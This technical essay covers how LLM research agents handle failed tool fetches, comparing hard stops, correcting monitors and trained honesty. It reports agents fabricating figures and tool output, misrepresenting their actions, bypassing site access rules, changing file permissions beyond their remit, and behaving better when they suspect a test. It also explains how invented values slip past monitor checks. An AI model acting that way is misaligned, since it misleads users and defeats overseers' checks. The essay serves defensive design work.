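"Empty" and "denied" should be kept separate because they have different causes, even though neither yields a figure. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. In one of them, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days because the operating system was denying access to the disk. It silently denied access to the diagnostic tools too, so they returned nothing, and the system logged this as normal. The logs now record a refusal separately from an empty result. Wu built and runs the system himself, and his classifications have not been independently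 checked.

Retries make sense only for transient errors. When Dip and colleagues had the harness send every call twice, agents completed 60.4% of tasks where the fault affected only the first call, compared with 47.6% under SilentGuard. When faults persisted, 74.4% of answers were wrong, the same as with no intervention. The retry limit can also be low with little loss. If a fault clears on half of all retries, as transient faults did in the longer tasks of Kaynar and colleagues, two retries recover three-quarters of the failed fetches.

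The code passes only usable content to the writing model. Dip and colleagues also tried a variant that accepted only checked counts but left the failed count visible. The three GPT-5.6 models then gave wrong answers in 31.5% to 36.1% of faulted runs, compared with at most 1.4% when the harness hid the count. On the open-weight models, about half of the errors in this variant occurred because agents kept querying until some other count passed the check.

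The retrieval record has to include failures, and the code should start each entry before it sends the request. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) shows why, using agents that run machine-learning experiments. In a matched comparison, a log that recorded only successful trials missed 43 of 50 trials. If every trial fails, such a log is empty and looks the same as the log of a run that never started. Wong's controlling code writes a marker before each trial, so even a crash leaves evidence.

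The same record supplies the failure report. For Corvane, the code could print this without calling a model at all:

```
Not answered: Corvane Cement, greenhouse-gas emissions, 2025
  Company's sustainability page   transient error   3 attempts, all timed out
  National emissions register     denied            403
  Commercial data provider        denied            login page
  Public emissions database       empty             no record for "Corvane"
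  Annual report (PDF)             unreadable        file cut off after page 40
```

Users often have no such list. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of issue reports from projects such as OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, found that silent errors were the most common symptom, with 108 issues compared with 71 for crashes. According to the study, a user may have to compare the agent's claims with its log of tool calls to notice a silent error.

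### What current frameworks do by default

Agent frameworks differ in what happens after an explicit error, and few of them stop by default in the way this design requires.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), which describes the July 2026 version of the standard, recommends that applications pass a tool's errors to the model, though application code may also act on the error flag. A tool can also declare an output schema, which formally describes the fields its results must contain. Developers could use a schema to require an outcome field in every fetch result, but the protocol's TypeScript library skips the schema check on results already flagged as errors. The code should therefore count any flagged result as a failure.

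A developer's code can do less about a failed fetch with Anthropic's fetch tool. One of the tool's eight error codes, `url_not_accessible`, covers web errors in general, so it doesn't show whether the site refused the request or was briefly down. Timing is a bigger obstacle. In the documented example, the fetch request, its result and the model's analysis all arrive in a single reply, so the model has already written its answer by the time the developer's code can read an error. The developer can discard that answer, or use one call to gather sources and a second call, without tools, to write the answer.

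LangGraph, LangChain's framework, comes closer to failing closed. By default, the component that runs its tools returns an error to the model only when the model supplied invalid arguments, according to the reference page *ToolNode*. Any other exception passes up to the developer's program and ends the run unless the program catches it. A developer can change one setting to send all errors to the model as messages instead. A reply on LangChain's forum, in *Best practices for catching and handling exceptions in LangGraph*, advises developers to raise an exception if they want the run to stop early.

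IBM's agent platform lets the developer choose how each step of a workflow handles errors. IBM's *Error handling* describes settings for the number of retries and the delay between them. When the retries run out, the developer can have the workflow stop with a message or branch to another path.

| System | After an explicit failure | What stops the run |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | The application should pass the error to the model | Nothing, unless the application acts on the flag |
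| Anthropic's fetch tool | The model receives an error code and keeps writing | Nothing, though the developer can discard the answer |
| LangGraph's ToolNode | Invalid arguments go to the model, other exceptions to the program | The exception, unless the program catches it |
| IBM's workflow steps | The step retries, then follows the developer's setting | The setting that shows a message and stops |

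All these mechanisms respond to errors the tool reports. LangGraph's default would end Corvane's run when the first address timed out, before the agent had tried the annual report. If the login page had come first, the run would have continued, because successfully fetching the wrong page doesn't raise an exception.

Many agents use a single model to gather information and write the answer, and that model decides when it has read enough. Code can still hold back the final answer. On count tasks, SilentGuard rejects an unverified count twice and then replies on the agent's behalf that the count cannot be determined.

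### How failures get lost on the way

Code can stop the task only if the failure reaches that code. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of 15 scientific tools, found 91 failures that neither the agent nor the user would learn about. Of these, 52 arose in the outside service's interface and 25 in the wrapper, the code that connects that interface to the agent. A better writing model could not have recovered the information that those layers had already dropped.

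One common cause is a wrapper that turns an exception into a string. GitLab's *Tool error propagation differs on a per tool basis*, a bug report about its own agent platform, describes a tool that asks a server to create a merge request (a proposal to add code to a project). The server refused with a 403, and the tool caught the exception and returned it as ordinary text. The surrounding code searched that text for five error phrases, found none, logged a success and moved on. GitLab lists at least four other tools with the same flaw and proposes changing them to pass their errors on.

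Error text can also end up in a cache. One of Wu's nightly jobs summarised about 290 notes with a language model. Some requests contained a malformed character, and the server rejected them with error 400. The job's logging function wrote these errors to the same channel as the summaries, so the cache stored them as content. A second model read the cache and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as a routine digest. Sending log messages to a separate channel fixed the problem. A cache of typed results would also have prevented it, because the code would have stored each outcome beside its text and rejected anything not marked usable.

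Programmers often write search functions that return an empty list if anything goes wrong. This keeps the program from crashing, but it makes an outage look the same as a search that found nothing. Meilisearch, a search-engine company, warns in its developer documentation that a model may invent an answer when a search has no matches. It suggests handling this case with instructions in the prompt, or with code that checks for an empty list and displays a message without relying on the model. Only the code check guarantees that the user sees the message.

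If the task stops only when a fetch fails, it will also continue when the search returns an empty list of addresses, because there was nothing to fetch. The minimum-evidence rule avoids this by counting usable results instead of failures.

A cancelled tool call may leave no result. In *fix(prebuilt): handle asyncio.CancelledError in ToolNode*, a proposed change to LangGraph, Gupta explains that Python does not class a cancellation as an ordinary exception, so LangGraph's error handling misses it even when the developer has set it to catch everything. The conversation then contains a tool call with no reply, and the next request to the model fails with an error about invalid history, which is inconvenient but safe. Gupta's change would instead give the model a message, marked as an error, that the tool was cancelled.

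Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have reported a worse outcome. yurukusa's *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects several reports from the product's public issue tracker. Issue 63538 describes the model inventing tool output, and even a user instruction, after some calls in a parallel batch were cancelled. In issue 63884, the model begins to describe results before the parallel tasks have finished. In early June 2026, the two issues had 15 and 11 reactions from other users. These are user complaints rather than controlled tests, so they don't show how often the fault occurs or what causes it. yurukusa reports them second-hand and sells a handbook on the problem. In the design above, a cancelled fetch would leave a record entry with a start and no finish, which the code can treat as a failure.

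### Failures inside subagents

Larger research agents often divide the work among subagents that each investigate one part of the question and return a short summary. If a subagent's fetches fail, the errors stay in its context. The main agent might receive only the sentence "Corvane's emissions fell to about 3.6 million tonnes", with no sign that the subagent never opened a page containing that figure.

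Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens. The closest evidence comes from compaction, in which an agent replaces its long history with a summary. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 runs, that action followed an entry in the summary. The agent's earlier tool outputs supported 4 of these entries, contradicted 3 and offered no support for the other 22. The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate how many summaries are wrong overall. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents a similar fault in Claude Code, where summaries recorded the partial output of timed-out commands as confirmed results and later sessions treated them as fact.

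Code should pass each subagent's retrieval record to the main program along with the summary. The main program can then apply the minimum-evidence rule to the combined record, counting a page only once if two subagents read it. If a subagent raises the all-sources-failed error, the main program should mark that question as unanswered. If the error goes to the main agent as text instead, whether the agent stops will once again depend on the model.

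The code that stops the task can also break without anyone noticing. For months, 67 of the 827 automatic checks in Wu's system always passed because a misnamed field had left them with no code to run. Wu discovered this when he deliberately broke something and the alarm did not go off. Developers can test a research pipeline the same way, by cutting off every source and confirming that the task ends in an error.

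### When every source fails

Suppose a question has five sources, and each fails 20% of the time independently of the others. The chance that all five fail is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or 0.032%. Now suppose that a shared fault, such as an expired access key or a broken network connection, takes down all five in 1% of tasks. With *c* as the chance of a shared fault, *p* as the chance that one source fails and *n* as the number of sources, the chance of total failure is

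P(all fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00032 ≈ 1.03%

In 100,000 tasks, independent failures alone would make all five sources fail 32 times, and the shared fault raises that number to about 1,032. When all five sources fail, the chance that the shared fault in the pipeline is responsible, rather than five independent failures, is 0.01 / 0.0103, or about 97%.

The conclusion depends on the number of sources and on how reliable they are.

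| Sources | Each fails | All fail, no shared fault | All fail, 1% shared fault | Share due to the shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0.032% | 1.03% | 97% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.8% | 1.79% | 56% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 4.96% | 20% |
| 5 | 50% | 3.1% | 4.09% | 24% |

Sources are also harder to fetch for some questions than for others. If 1% of questions concern obscure or paywalled material for which each source fails 80% of the time, those questions alone cause total failure in about 0.33% of all tasks, ten times the rate the simple model gives. These sources fail together because of the question, so repairing the pipeline would not help.

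The typed outcomes help separate these cases. Timeouts from five unrelated sites suggest a fault in the pipeline's own network connection, and five refusals suggest that its address is on a block list. Five empty results are more likely to mean a badly worded query or a figure that nobody has published. Code can test for a network fault by fetching a page known to be online.

Shared faults occur in practice. In Wu's system, an automated tool added the same faulty line to eight job scripts. All eight hit an error, and a guard designed to fail open caught it and skipped the new validation step. The all-sources-failed error should therefore alert the people who run the pipeline as well as the user. If the pipeline answers from memory instead, it will keep producing unsupported answers until someone happens to check one.

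### One dead source need not stop the report

The design above stops only when the remaining evidence falls below the minimum for a question the report must answer. It doesn't stop at the first failure because web pages often fail to load. If each of 30 sources fails 20% of the time, at least one will fail in 99.9% of reports, so a pipeline that stopped at the first failure would almost never finish.

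The minimum-evidence rule sets out what each question needs. For a profile of Corvane, a developer might write the following rules.

| Question | Minimum evidence | If the minimum is not met |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse-gas emissions in 2025 | The annual report or the national register, or two other independent sources that agree | Stop the task |
| Current chair | One source from the past year | Leave out and list as unanswered |
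| Press reaction to the climate plan | One news article | Leave out and list as unanswered |

Under these rules, losing the commercial data provider doesn't stop the task if the annual report loads. A rule can also make one source compulsory, such as a contract the user has asked the agent to summarise. If only a news article about the contract is available, the task should stop, because the agent can't summarise the contract from the article.

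Whether a failed question should stop the whole task depends on what the user asked for. If the user asked only for Corvane's 2025 emissions, there is nothing left to report. If the emissions figure was one of 12 items in a company profile, a developer could make it optional, and the pipeline would deliver the other 11 with a note about the missing one, generated by code from the retrieval record. The model never receives the failed question, so it has less opportunity to invent an answer. The code must also mark as unanswered any question that depends on the missing answer, such as a ranking of Corvane against its competitors that needs the emissions figure.

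Fixed rules suit tasks that a company runs repeatedly, such as writing the same profile for hundreds of suppliers. For an open-ended request, a model has to divide the task into questions and propose the minimum evidence for each, so the rules again depend on its judgement. It could require too little evidence or omit an important question. But if the code saves the rules before the first fetch, the model can't relax them when it finds sources missing.

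The rule establishes only that evidence exists. A model with one good source can still add a figure that the source doesn't contain, so the pipeline must also check that what the model writes comes from its sources.

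## The case for correcting the agent and continuing

Stopping a task prevents the agent from giving the user an invented figure, but it also withholds any answer the agent could still have reached. Many failures are partial or temporary. A request that timed out may succeed on a retry, another site may publish the same table, and a truncated report may still answer half the questions. On this view, the pipeline should report the error to the agent and let it continue.

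Agents can often get around a blocked page. Liu and colleagues tested 13 models on barriers recorded from real websites. When a legitimate copy or another version existed, the models found it 70.1% of the time on average, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol found it 95.5% of the time. The researchers chose the cases, so these figures don't measure how often an alternative exists on the web.

A pipeline with a minimum-evidence rule also tries other sources before it stops, so the two views agree up to that point. They differ on whether a check that rejects the agent's evidence or answer should end the task or send the agent back with an objection. Every check will sometimes be wrong. If a mistaken check ends the task, the user loses a correct answer. If the agent gets an objection instead, it can look again and resubmit, and the mistake may cause only a short delay.

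### How the monitor works

Kaynar and colleagues built their monitor on this reasoning. The monitor combines ordinary code with a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is stronger than any agent it supervises.

During the task, the monitor does nothing until a tool returns an error. From then on it reviews every step, along with counts of identical retries and consecutive errors, and it can add an instruction to the agent's next turn up to five times per run. For timeouts and refusals, its advice follows much the same retry rules as the pipeline that stops. For malformed or partial data, the agent may retry once and should then treat the data as unavailable. If no other route exists, the monitor is prompted to treat an honest report as the correct outcome.

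When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor can apply four checks.

| Check | Run by | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Code | Extracts the answer's main values and objects if none of them appears in any tool output |
| Missing values | Code | If the answer contains no value to check, asks the agent to restate its result, then checks again |
| Recomputation | Code | Recalculates sums, averages and counts from the retrieved rows and objects to a mismatch |
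| Drift | Model | Objects if the answer addresses a materially different question |

Totals are recomputed before any objection that they are ungrounded, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output. For example, the agent that should have reported revenue of $48,750 would not have found that number in any single row. After an objection, the agent may revise its answer and resubmit it once.

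Suppose the agent reports that Corvane Cement emitted 3.6 million tonnes in 2025. The grounding check doesn't find that number in the fetched content and flags it, so the agent can look for another copy of the annual report or say that it has no figure. But the check flags a problem only if none of the main values appears in that content. If the agent writes that emissions fell from 3.8 million tonnes to 3.6 million, the invented 2025 figure could pass because the 2024 figure is genuine.

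An early version of the monitor asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 39 rejected correct answers and 46 rejected wrong ones. Used as a hard block, the check would have discarded almost as many correct answers as wrong ones. Kaynar and colleagues therefore moved the checking of numbers into code and left the model to judge only drift.

### What the monitor changed

The monitor raised the share of correct answers and reduced fabrication. A variant without the drift check did nearly as well on correct answers but let through more fabrications.

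| Faulted runs with | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Code checks, no drift check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |

The rise in correct answers is the best evidence for continuing, because a block can turn a fabrication into an honest failure but can't supply the right figure. Honest failures also became less common with the monitor, so some agents that would have given up must have gone on to find the answer.

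Weak agents gained most: the small Llama model's share of correct answers rose from 19% to 39% and the larger one's from 33% to 55%, while DeepSeek's rose from 68% to 74%. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its share of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. Some of the gain may therefore come from a strong model coaching weaker ones, rather than from the checks on the final answer. The coaching also adds substantial computation, since the monitor called its model 6.4 times per run on average, while the agents took about 11 steps.

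The monitor missed most truncated and other partial data. The fabrication rate for this fault fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and was 40.7% with the drift check switched off. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the monitor never acted, because it acts only after an error and a truncated result doesn't produce one. Recomputation can't help either when rows are missing, because it would add up the same half of the revenue table and confirm the wrong total of $32,000.

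Kaynar and colleagues argue that instructions are better than blocks because an agent can recover from a false objection. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. No arm of their experiment ended the task after a failed check, so the results show only that this monitor is better than no monitor. Haiku's lost answers also suggest that agents don't always recover. They acknowledge that the recomputation check misread some tasks and vetoed correct answers.

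### Advice works when it names another route

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested a way to advise agents without using a stronger model to coach them. The software learns rules from fault-free runs, for example that a price is always positive. When a tool result breaks a rule, the software leaves the result in place and adds a note that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could use. Across four models, agents completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) without these notes and 90 of 320 (28.1%) with them.

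The list of tools accounted for the gain. When Panthi and Abdelfattah removed it and kept the warning, agents did no better than those given no note, and restoring it raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. More detail about the fault made no detectable difference. Even with the list, agents failed in 230 of the 320 runs. The study measured completion rather than fabrication, so those runs could have ended in honest or false reports. Panthi and Abdelfattah compared their design with a hard guard only in concept.

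This helps explain why advice did so little in the counting experiment by Dip and colleagues, where agents usually reported the flagged count anyway. Those agents rarely had any way to obtain the right count, and an agent that learns its only figure is bad can then only abstain or ignore the warning. Kaynar and colleagues gave every task an alternative path.

Encouraging an agent in general terms to recover is a poor substitute for telling it which route to take. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) broke tools while agents carried out prescribed tasks in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. In three comparisons with a neutral reminder, recovery advice changed the success rate by −8.33, 0.00 and +1.06 percentage points, although missing outcomes leave the last two inconclusive. A revised policy did better in a later study, with 161 successes in 192 planned runs compared with 142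 for neutral feedback.

Wrong advice in an error message can be worse than no advice. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested error messages that included an incorrect recovery step, a terminal command. Removing that step and leaving only the cause of the error raised the recovery rate by 37.5 percentage points. When the error was a missing permission, however, agents recovered more often if the message named the login tool (53% of trials) than if it only told them to re-authorize (28%).

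The timing and placement of advice matter too. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that reminders without a limit sometimes fired on every step, and the agent began looping on the reminder. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), the same feedback produced different behaviour in 13 open models depending on where it appeared in the conversation and how much of the failed exchange remained. A correction that works with one model and layout may not work with another.

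### A platform that removed its verdict layer

*Research-Native by Construction* (2026), by the IdeaHorizon team, describes blocking in practice. The team's platform runs long scientific projects, with separate agents for tasks such as searching the literature, running experiments and writing papers. It once had a layer of checks that ran after each agent and decided whether to accept the agent's work.

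The team searched 324 internal transcripts and found 87 sequences in which a check had failed. Agents later corrected the problem in 11 of them, and in the other 76 the work never passed again. The writing agent ran 17 times under a layer that rejected finished runs, and it never completed. The team removed the layer after concluding that rejecting a finished run could not fix it, because rejection can't change what has already happened.

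It also found faults in the checks. Some relied on reports from the agent's own tools, so the agent was in effect certifying itself. One required at least five citations, so an agent could pass by scattering five references through the text, while a short paper with three good ones failed. Another checked a dangerous command's authorization only after the command had run.

The 76 failures could have come from bad checks or from bad work. If the rejected papers contained invented results, the layer worked as intended. In other cases the evidence may have been missing, so that no revision could have passed. To separate these explanations, someone would have to count how many of the 76 cases contained sound work. The IdeaHorizon team reports no such count and no comparison of the platform with and without the layer. It also warns that the figures come from its own earlier system and are not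 a benchmark.

The team still uses blocking rules, but it moved them to earlier points in the process and kept the old checks as information for a reviewing agent. The platform now will not start an experiment without a fixed plan, or write a paper when the record contains no evidence for any of the plan's conditions. The second rule closely resembles the all-sources-failed error. The team's experience is therefore stronger evidence against judging finished work than against stopping when evidence is missing.

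The new rules can also block honest work. In one project, an agent gathered evidence for 12 conditions but added a question number to the front of each label. The code found no labels that matched the plan and counted zero conditions as met, so the platform did not write the paper. The platform now gives agents the accepted labels in advance, and a mismatch produces an error that lists them. This kind of check still stops the work, but it gives the agent the information it needs to correct an honest mistake.

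Correcting an agent can also lead it to fabricate. One of the platform's checks required a numerical threshold that would prove a hypothesis wrong. For a historical topic with nothing to measure, the model made one up, by which a 20-year gap in the record would refute the hypothesis. An agent may do the same when a monitor sends back its answer for lacking a value, so the monitor has to compare any new value with the tool outputs before accepting it.

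### Fallback sources

A pipeline that continues after failing to fetch a source needs something to use in its place. The options differ in how much they change the answer, and using each one is honest only under certain conditions.

| Fallback | Example for Corvane | Stays honest if |
|---|---|---|
| Another source | A regulator's table replaces the annual report | It measures the same thing for the same year, and the answer names it |
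| Archived copy | A web archive holds the full PDF | It is the edition the user asked for, or the answer gives the difference |
| Narrower question | The agent finds emissions from Corvane's own plants but not from its suppliers | The answer states the narrower scope beside the figure |
| Partial report | The profile has 11 of its 12 items | The missing item appears as a gap, and no conclusion depends on it |

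Finding a legitimate alternative takes work. In the simulated web that Liu and colleagues built, legitimate copies were an average of 4.2 requests away, behind archives and scholarly indexes, while look-alike pages ranked high in ordinary search. Agents found a legitimate alternative in only 35.2% of the cases where one existed. When none existed, they gave an honest report with the correct reason 58.0% of the time.

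Agents that were better at finding alternatives were not more honest when none existed. MiniMax-3.1-Flash recovered in 42.7% of the recoverable cases but reported honestly in just 19.1% of those with no alternative. The more cautious Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 27.6% and 88.0%. MiniMax-3.1-Flash is more dangerous in a pipeline that encourages persistence, because it will usually return something whether or not a legitimate source exists.

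Agents also broke access rules in 17.7% of the runs on replayed real sites, for example by disguising their identity or ignoring a site's instructions to automated visitors. Access can also be a problem inside a company's own systems. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the permissions on a locked file, DeepSeek's share of correct answers on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Changing the permissions could be a repair or a breach, depending on why someone locked the file. A pipeline should therefore list the fallbacks an agent may use, rather than accept any route that produces the data.

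Agents can be slow to abandon a broken source even after judging its results useless. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a search tool that returned irrelevant text and a backup tool that worked. Two Qwen3 models switched at the first useless result, but by the fourth action Llama 3.1 8B had switched on only 17% of questions and Qwen2.5-7B on 49%. The Llama model answered 5% of questions correctly, compared with 50% when the main tool worked. Switching began to follow the evidence when code disabled the broken tool after the agent had judged five of its results useless. Code can therefore block one source while the task continues.

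The simplest fallback is to return search results without a written conclusion. Meilisearch advises developers to return ordinary keyword results when its agent-based search fails. The user has to read the documents to find an answer, but there is no model-written summary that could misreport them.

### How a fallback changes the question

A more persistent agent has more chances to answer something the user didn't ask. *AX is the New AEO* (2026), a study of how agents read business websites, found that agents answered anyway in about 99% of tasks where they hit a dead end on a site, mostly by using other web pages. The business's own pages supplied 78% of the answer on sites that agents could read easily, compared with 58% on sites that they couldn't. Outside sources may be fine for a shop's opening hours, but a user who asks what Corvane itself reported needs Corvane's figure. An outside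 estimate answers a different question, even if it is accurate.

Loosening a search can have the same effect. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes calls to a commercial service that finds people by job title and company size. A correctly written search for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 records. Writing the range with a hyphen instead of a comma returned 160,884, exactly as many as a search with no size limit. The server had discarded the limit and reported success. An agent may also drop a filter itself when a search returns nothing, then report the longer list of results as if they answered the original question. *SilentProbe* uses the term "semantic downgrade" for a caller weakening its own request to fit the terms a service documents.

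The resulting answer can be entirely true, so a grounding check will pass it. The monitor's drift check is meant to catch this, but it relies on a model's judgement. A pipeline can make that judgement easier by saving the question as separate fields before the first fetch. For Corvane, these would be the company, quantity, year and scope. The code can then compare them with the fields of every later query. If the agent changes 2025 to 2024, or drops suppliers from the scope, the code adds the change to the retrieval record and prints it beside the figure.

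### Memory in place of a source

When every search fails, an agent has only the model's memory to fall back on. *AlphaEval* (2026) evaluates agents on tasks from real companies, including reports on recent developments in AI. It attributes about 30% of the failures on those reports to models that used outdated training data without any warning after their search tools failed to find current information. In one example, a user asked about a legal-software company's latest funding round, and Claude Opus 4.6 supplied data from an earlier one.

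Some researchers want agents to use their memory because it is sometimes right. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes models that abandoned a correct remembered answer because a tool had returned nothing. Zhang and colleagues used code to force an answer after five useless results in a row. Claude Haiku 4.5 was then right on 114 of 284 questions, only one of which it had answered on its own.

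Whether that result supports continuing depends on the scoring. A wrong answer scores the same as no answer, so guessing can only raise the score. Haiku was still wrong on 170 questions, or about 60%. The models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did worse, with only 15 to 17% of their forced answers correct. As in the search experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues, the questions covered Wikipedia topics, which favour answering from memory.

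An answer from the model's memory can still be useful as a lead if the reader knows where it came from. When the retrieval record contains no usable content for a question, the code can label the answer "from memory, unverified" without relying on the model to disclose it. The code should also keep such answers out of the evidence for later steps, because otherwise a remembered figure could appear later in the report without its label.

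### Partial reports with marked gaps

A partial report keeps the agent's findings and shows what is missing. The IdeaHorizon team's platform writes one when the record contains evidence for only some of the planned conditions, and it passes the list of missing items to the writing agent. Questions the researchers withdraw stay in the paper's limitations section. In one finished manuscript, the lines for the author, funding and competing interests state that earlier steps had not supplied the information, which a model asked to produce a complete-looking paper could easily have invented.

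The platform also accepts estimates, but only with a basis and a reason for not measuring the quantity directly, and it counts them separately as "degraded" results. The same rule would allow an honest version of Corvane's invented figure. Suppose the first 40 pages of the annual report also gave 2023 emissions as 4.0 million tonnes. The agent could then write: "I could not find the 2025 figure because the report cuts off after page 40. If emissions fell by 5% again, as they did in 2024, they would be about 3.6 million tonnes." The number is the same as in the fabricated answer, but the reader can see where it came from and decide whether to use it.

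When someone shortens a report, they can easily drop the note that a figure is missing. If the missing 2025 figure is mentioned only in the body, and the summary describes Corvane's emissions as "lower than last year", most readers will remember the summary. The note belongs wherever the figure would have appeared, including tables and the opening paragraph.

Other programs also need to be able to detect that material is missing. On the IdeaHorizon platform, a writing agent once concluded that it lacked material, wrote an accurate report of what was missing and ended normally. The platform recorded the run as completed because the agent had produced every required file. The coordinating agent detected no failure and restarted the writing agent with the same inputs, and the writing agent reached the same conclusion. The platform now won't repeat a blocked run until its sources or instructions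 change. A research pipeline likewise needs a separate status for partial results, so that the next program doesn't treat an account of missing evidence as a finished report.

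## The case for relying on the model to report the failure

Stopping the task and correcting the agent both depend on detecting that a fetch has failed. In many pipelines, only the model that writes the answer reads the fetched text. Ordinary code can check that the commercial data provider returned status 200. But recognizing that the response is a login page, or that Corvane's annual report stops before the emissions table, requires reading the text in light of the question, which the model already does.

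The other two views also require this judgement. A pipeline has to classify each reply before it can stop the task, and developers will often need a model to classify failures that have no error code. In most runs with partial data, the monitor that Kaynar and colleagues built never acted, because it needed an error to trigger it and none occurred. An agent that noticed and reported the missing rows would have done better.

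A model that reliably reported failures would also help where code can't step in before the model answers, as with Anthropic's fetch tool. No one would have to write rules for every kind of login page, placeholder and half-loaded document.

Models often don't report the failure, as the experiments above showed. Supporters of relying on them could reply that developers can change how models behave, and that training and prompting have already produced large improvements.

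### Training models to admit failure

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can teach a model to invent answers. Suppose the agent's search tool is down, and the grader gives 1 point for an answer it accepts and 0 for anything else. If an invented answer has a probability *p* of being right by luck or of fooling the grader, inventing one scores *p* points on average, while admitting the failure scores 0. Training then favours invention even when *p* is tiny. If the grader instead gives *r* points for admitting the failure, doing so scores higher on average than inventing an answer whenever *r* > *p*.

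OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the report on tests and risks published with the model, describes training of this kind. OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o3, sometimes claimed to have done things it hadn't, and earlier models invented information when a browsing tool was unreliable. OpenAI therefore gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks it could not fully complete and rewarded it for saying so. Some tasks required a tool, such as a web browser, that OpenAI had disabled or set to return error codes. Others asked for code the agent had no means of finishing, or left out something essential, such as the image a question was about.

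OpenAI then measured how often each model's response misrepresented its reasoning or its actions.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

All three tests resemble the situations in the training, so they show mainly that a model can learn to admit the kinds of failure it has practised on. OpenAI also used AbstentionBench, an outside research group's benchmark of unanswerable and badly posed questions. GPT-5 abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3, a much smaller gain than on the other three tests.

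The broken tools in the training were either disabled or returned error codes, so the failures were signalled. An agent that has learned to report failure when it sees an error code may still trust a useless page returned with a success code. The figures also don't measure how often the model reports failure when its tools are working. If a grader rewarded those reports too, a model would do best by giving up on any question where its chance of answering correctly was below *r*.

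### What newer models do

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a "Broken Search Tool" test, in which the model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge that the tool was unavailable. With the maximum reasoning budget, GPT-6 Astra failed in 1.6% of cases and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 77.8%.

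Sol's 77.8% failure rate is surprising, since OpenAI released the model after GPT-5. The rate isn't comparable with GPT-5's 11%, because the 2025 and 2026 tests differ. Still, the training that made GPT-5 more honest about broken tools clearly did not ensure that later models would report them reliably. Perhaps OpenAI's later training weakened the habit of reporting broken tools, or the habit never covered this situation.

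A model can fail this test without fabricating anything, because an answer from memory that doesn't mention the missing search counts as a failure even if it is correct. OpenAI ran the test without the standard prompt it uses in its products to discourage such behaviour, so ChatGPT users probably see lower failure rates. A developer who writes a prompt from scratch may see rates closer to the test result.

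The size of the improvement depends on the version of the test and on the model. In the original text of the card, Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's. In the later appendix that the figures above come from, it was nearly fifty times Astra's, but OpenAI had slightly revised the test in between. On the revised test, GPT-6 Sol failed about one-sixteenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas GPT-6 Luna failed about a third as often as GPT-5.6 Luna. A developer can't assume that every model in a new family has improved equally.

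The gain looks smaller in ordinary work. OpenAI had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol complete the final turn of 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees. A monitoring model flagged low-severity misbehaviour, which includes overstating confidence and claiming success too readily, in 19.46% of tasks for Sol and 13.62% for Astra, a drop of 30% rather than 98%. The flags also cover conduct unrelated to honesty, such as ignoring instructions, so they are only a rough guide.

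Part of the difference may arise because the search test is artificial. In the employee tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed that it was aware it might be in a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. A missing search tool is easy to recognise as a trick, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use.

Anthropic has had similar problems, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section called "Misrepresenting tool results". *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which the model lacks a capability that the request requires. Mythos Preview avoided inventing a result in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for Opus 4.5. The earlier models often wrote fake tool calls and results, while Mythos Preview said that it lacked the tool and suggested an alternative.

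Here too a newer model, Opus 4.6, did worse than the one before it. A developer who relies on the model's honesty therefore has to retest that honesty at every upgrade, even when staying with the same company's models.

General claims about honesty are a poor substitute for such a test. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 4.8 With Gains in Coding and Honesty* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the new model as about four times less likely than its predecessor to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. Within a week of the release, yurukusa was collecting user complaints that the same model reported output from tools that had never run. Both could easily be true, because reviewing finished code and admitting that a tool returned nothing are different skills.

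Most of these figures come from the companies that sell the models. The closest independent evidence is less encouraging. In the search experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 rarely abstained, even when the tool reported that a search had failed. The agents were free to answer from memory, so the result doesn't contradict the system cards, but it shows that a strong model won't necessarily stop when a search fails.

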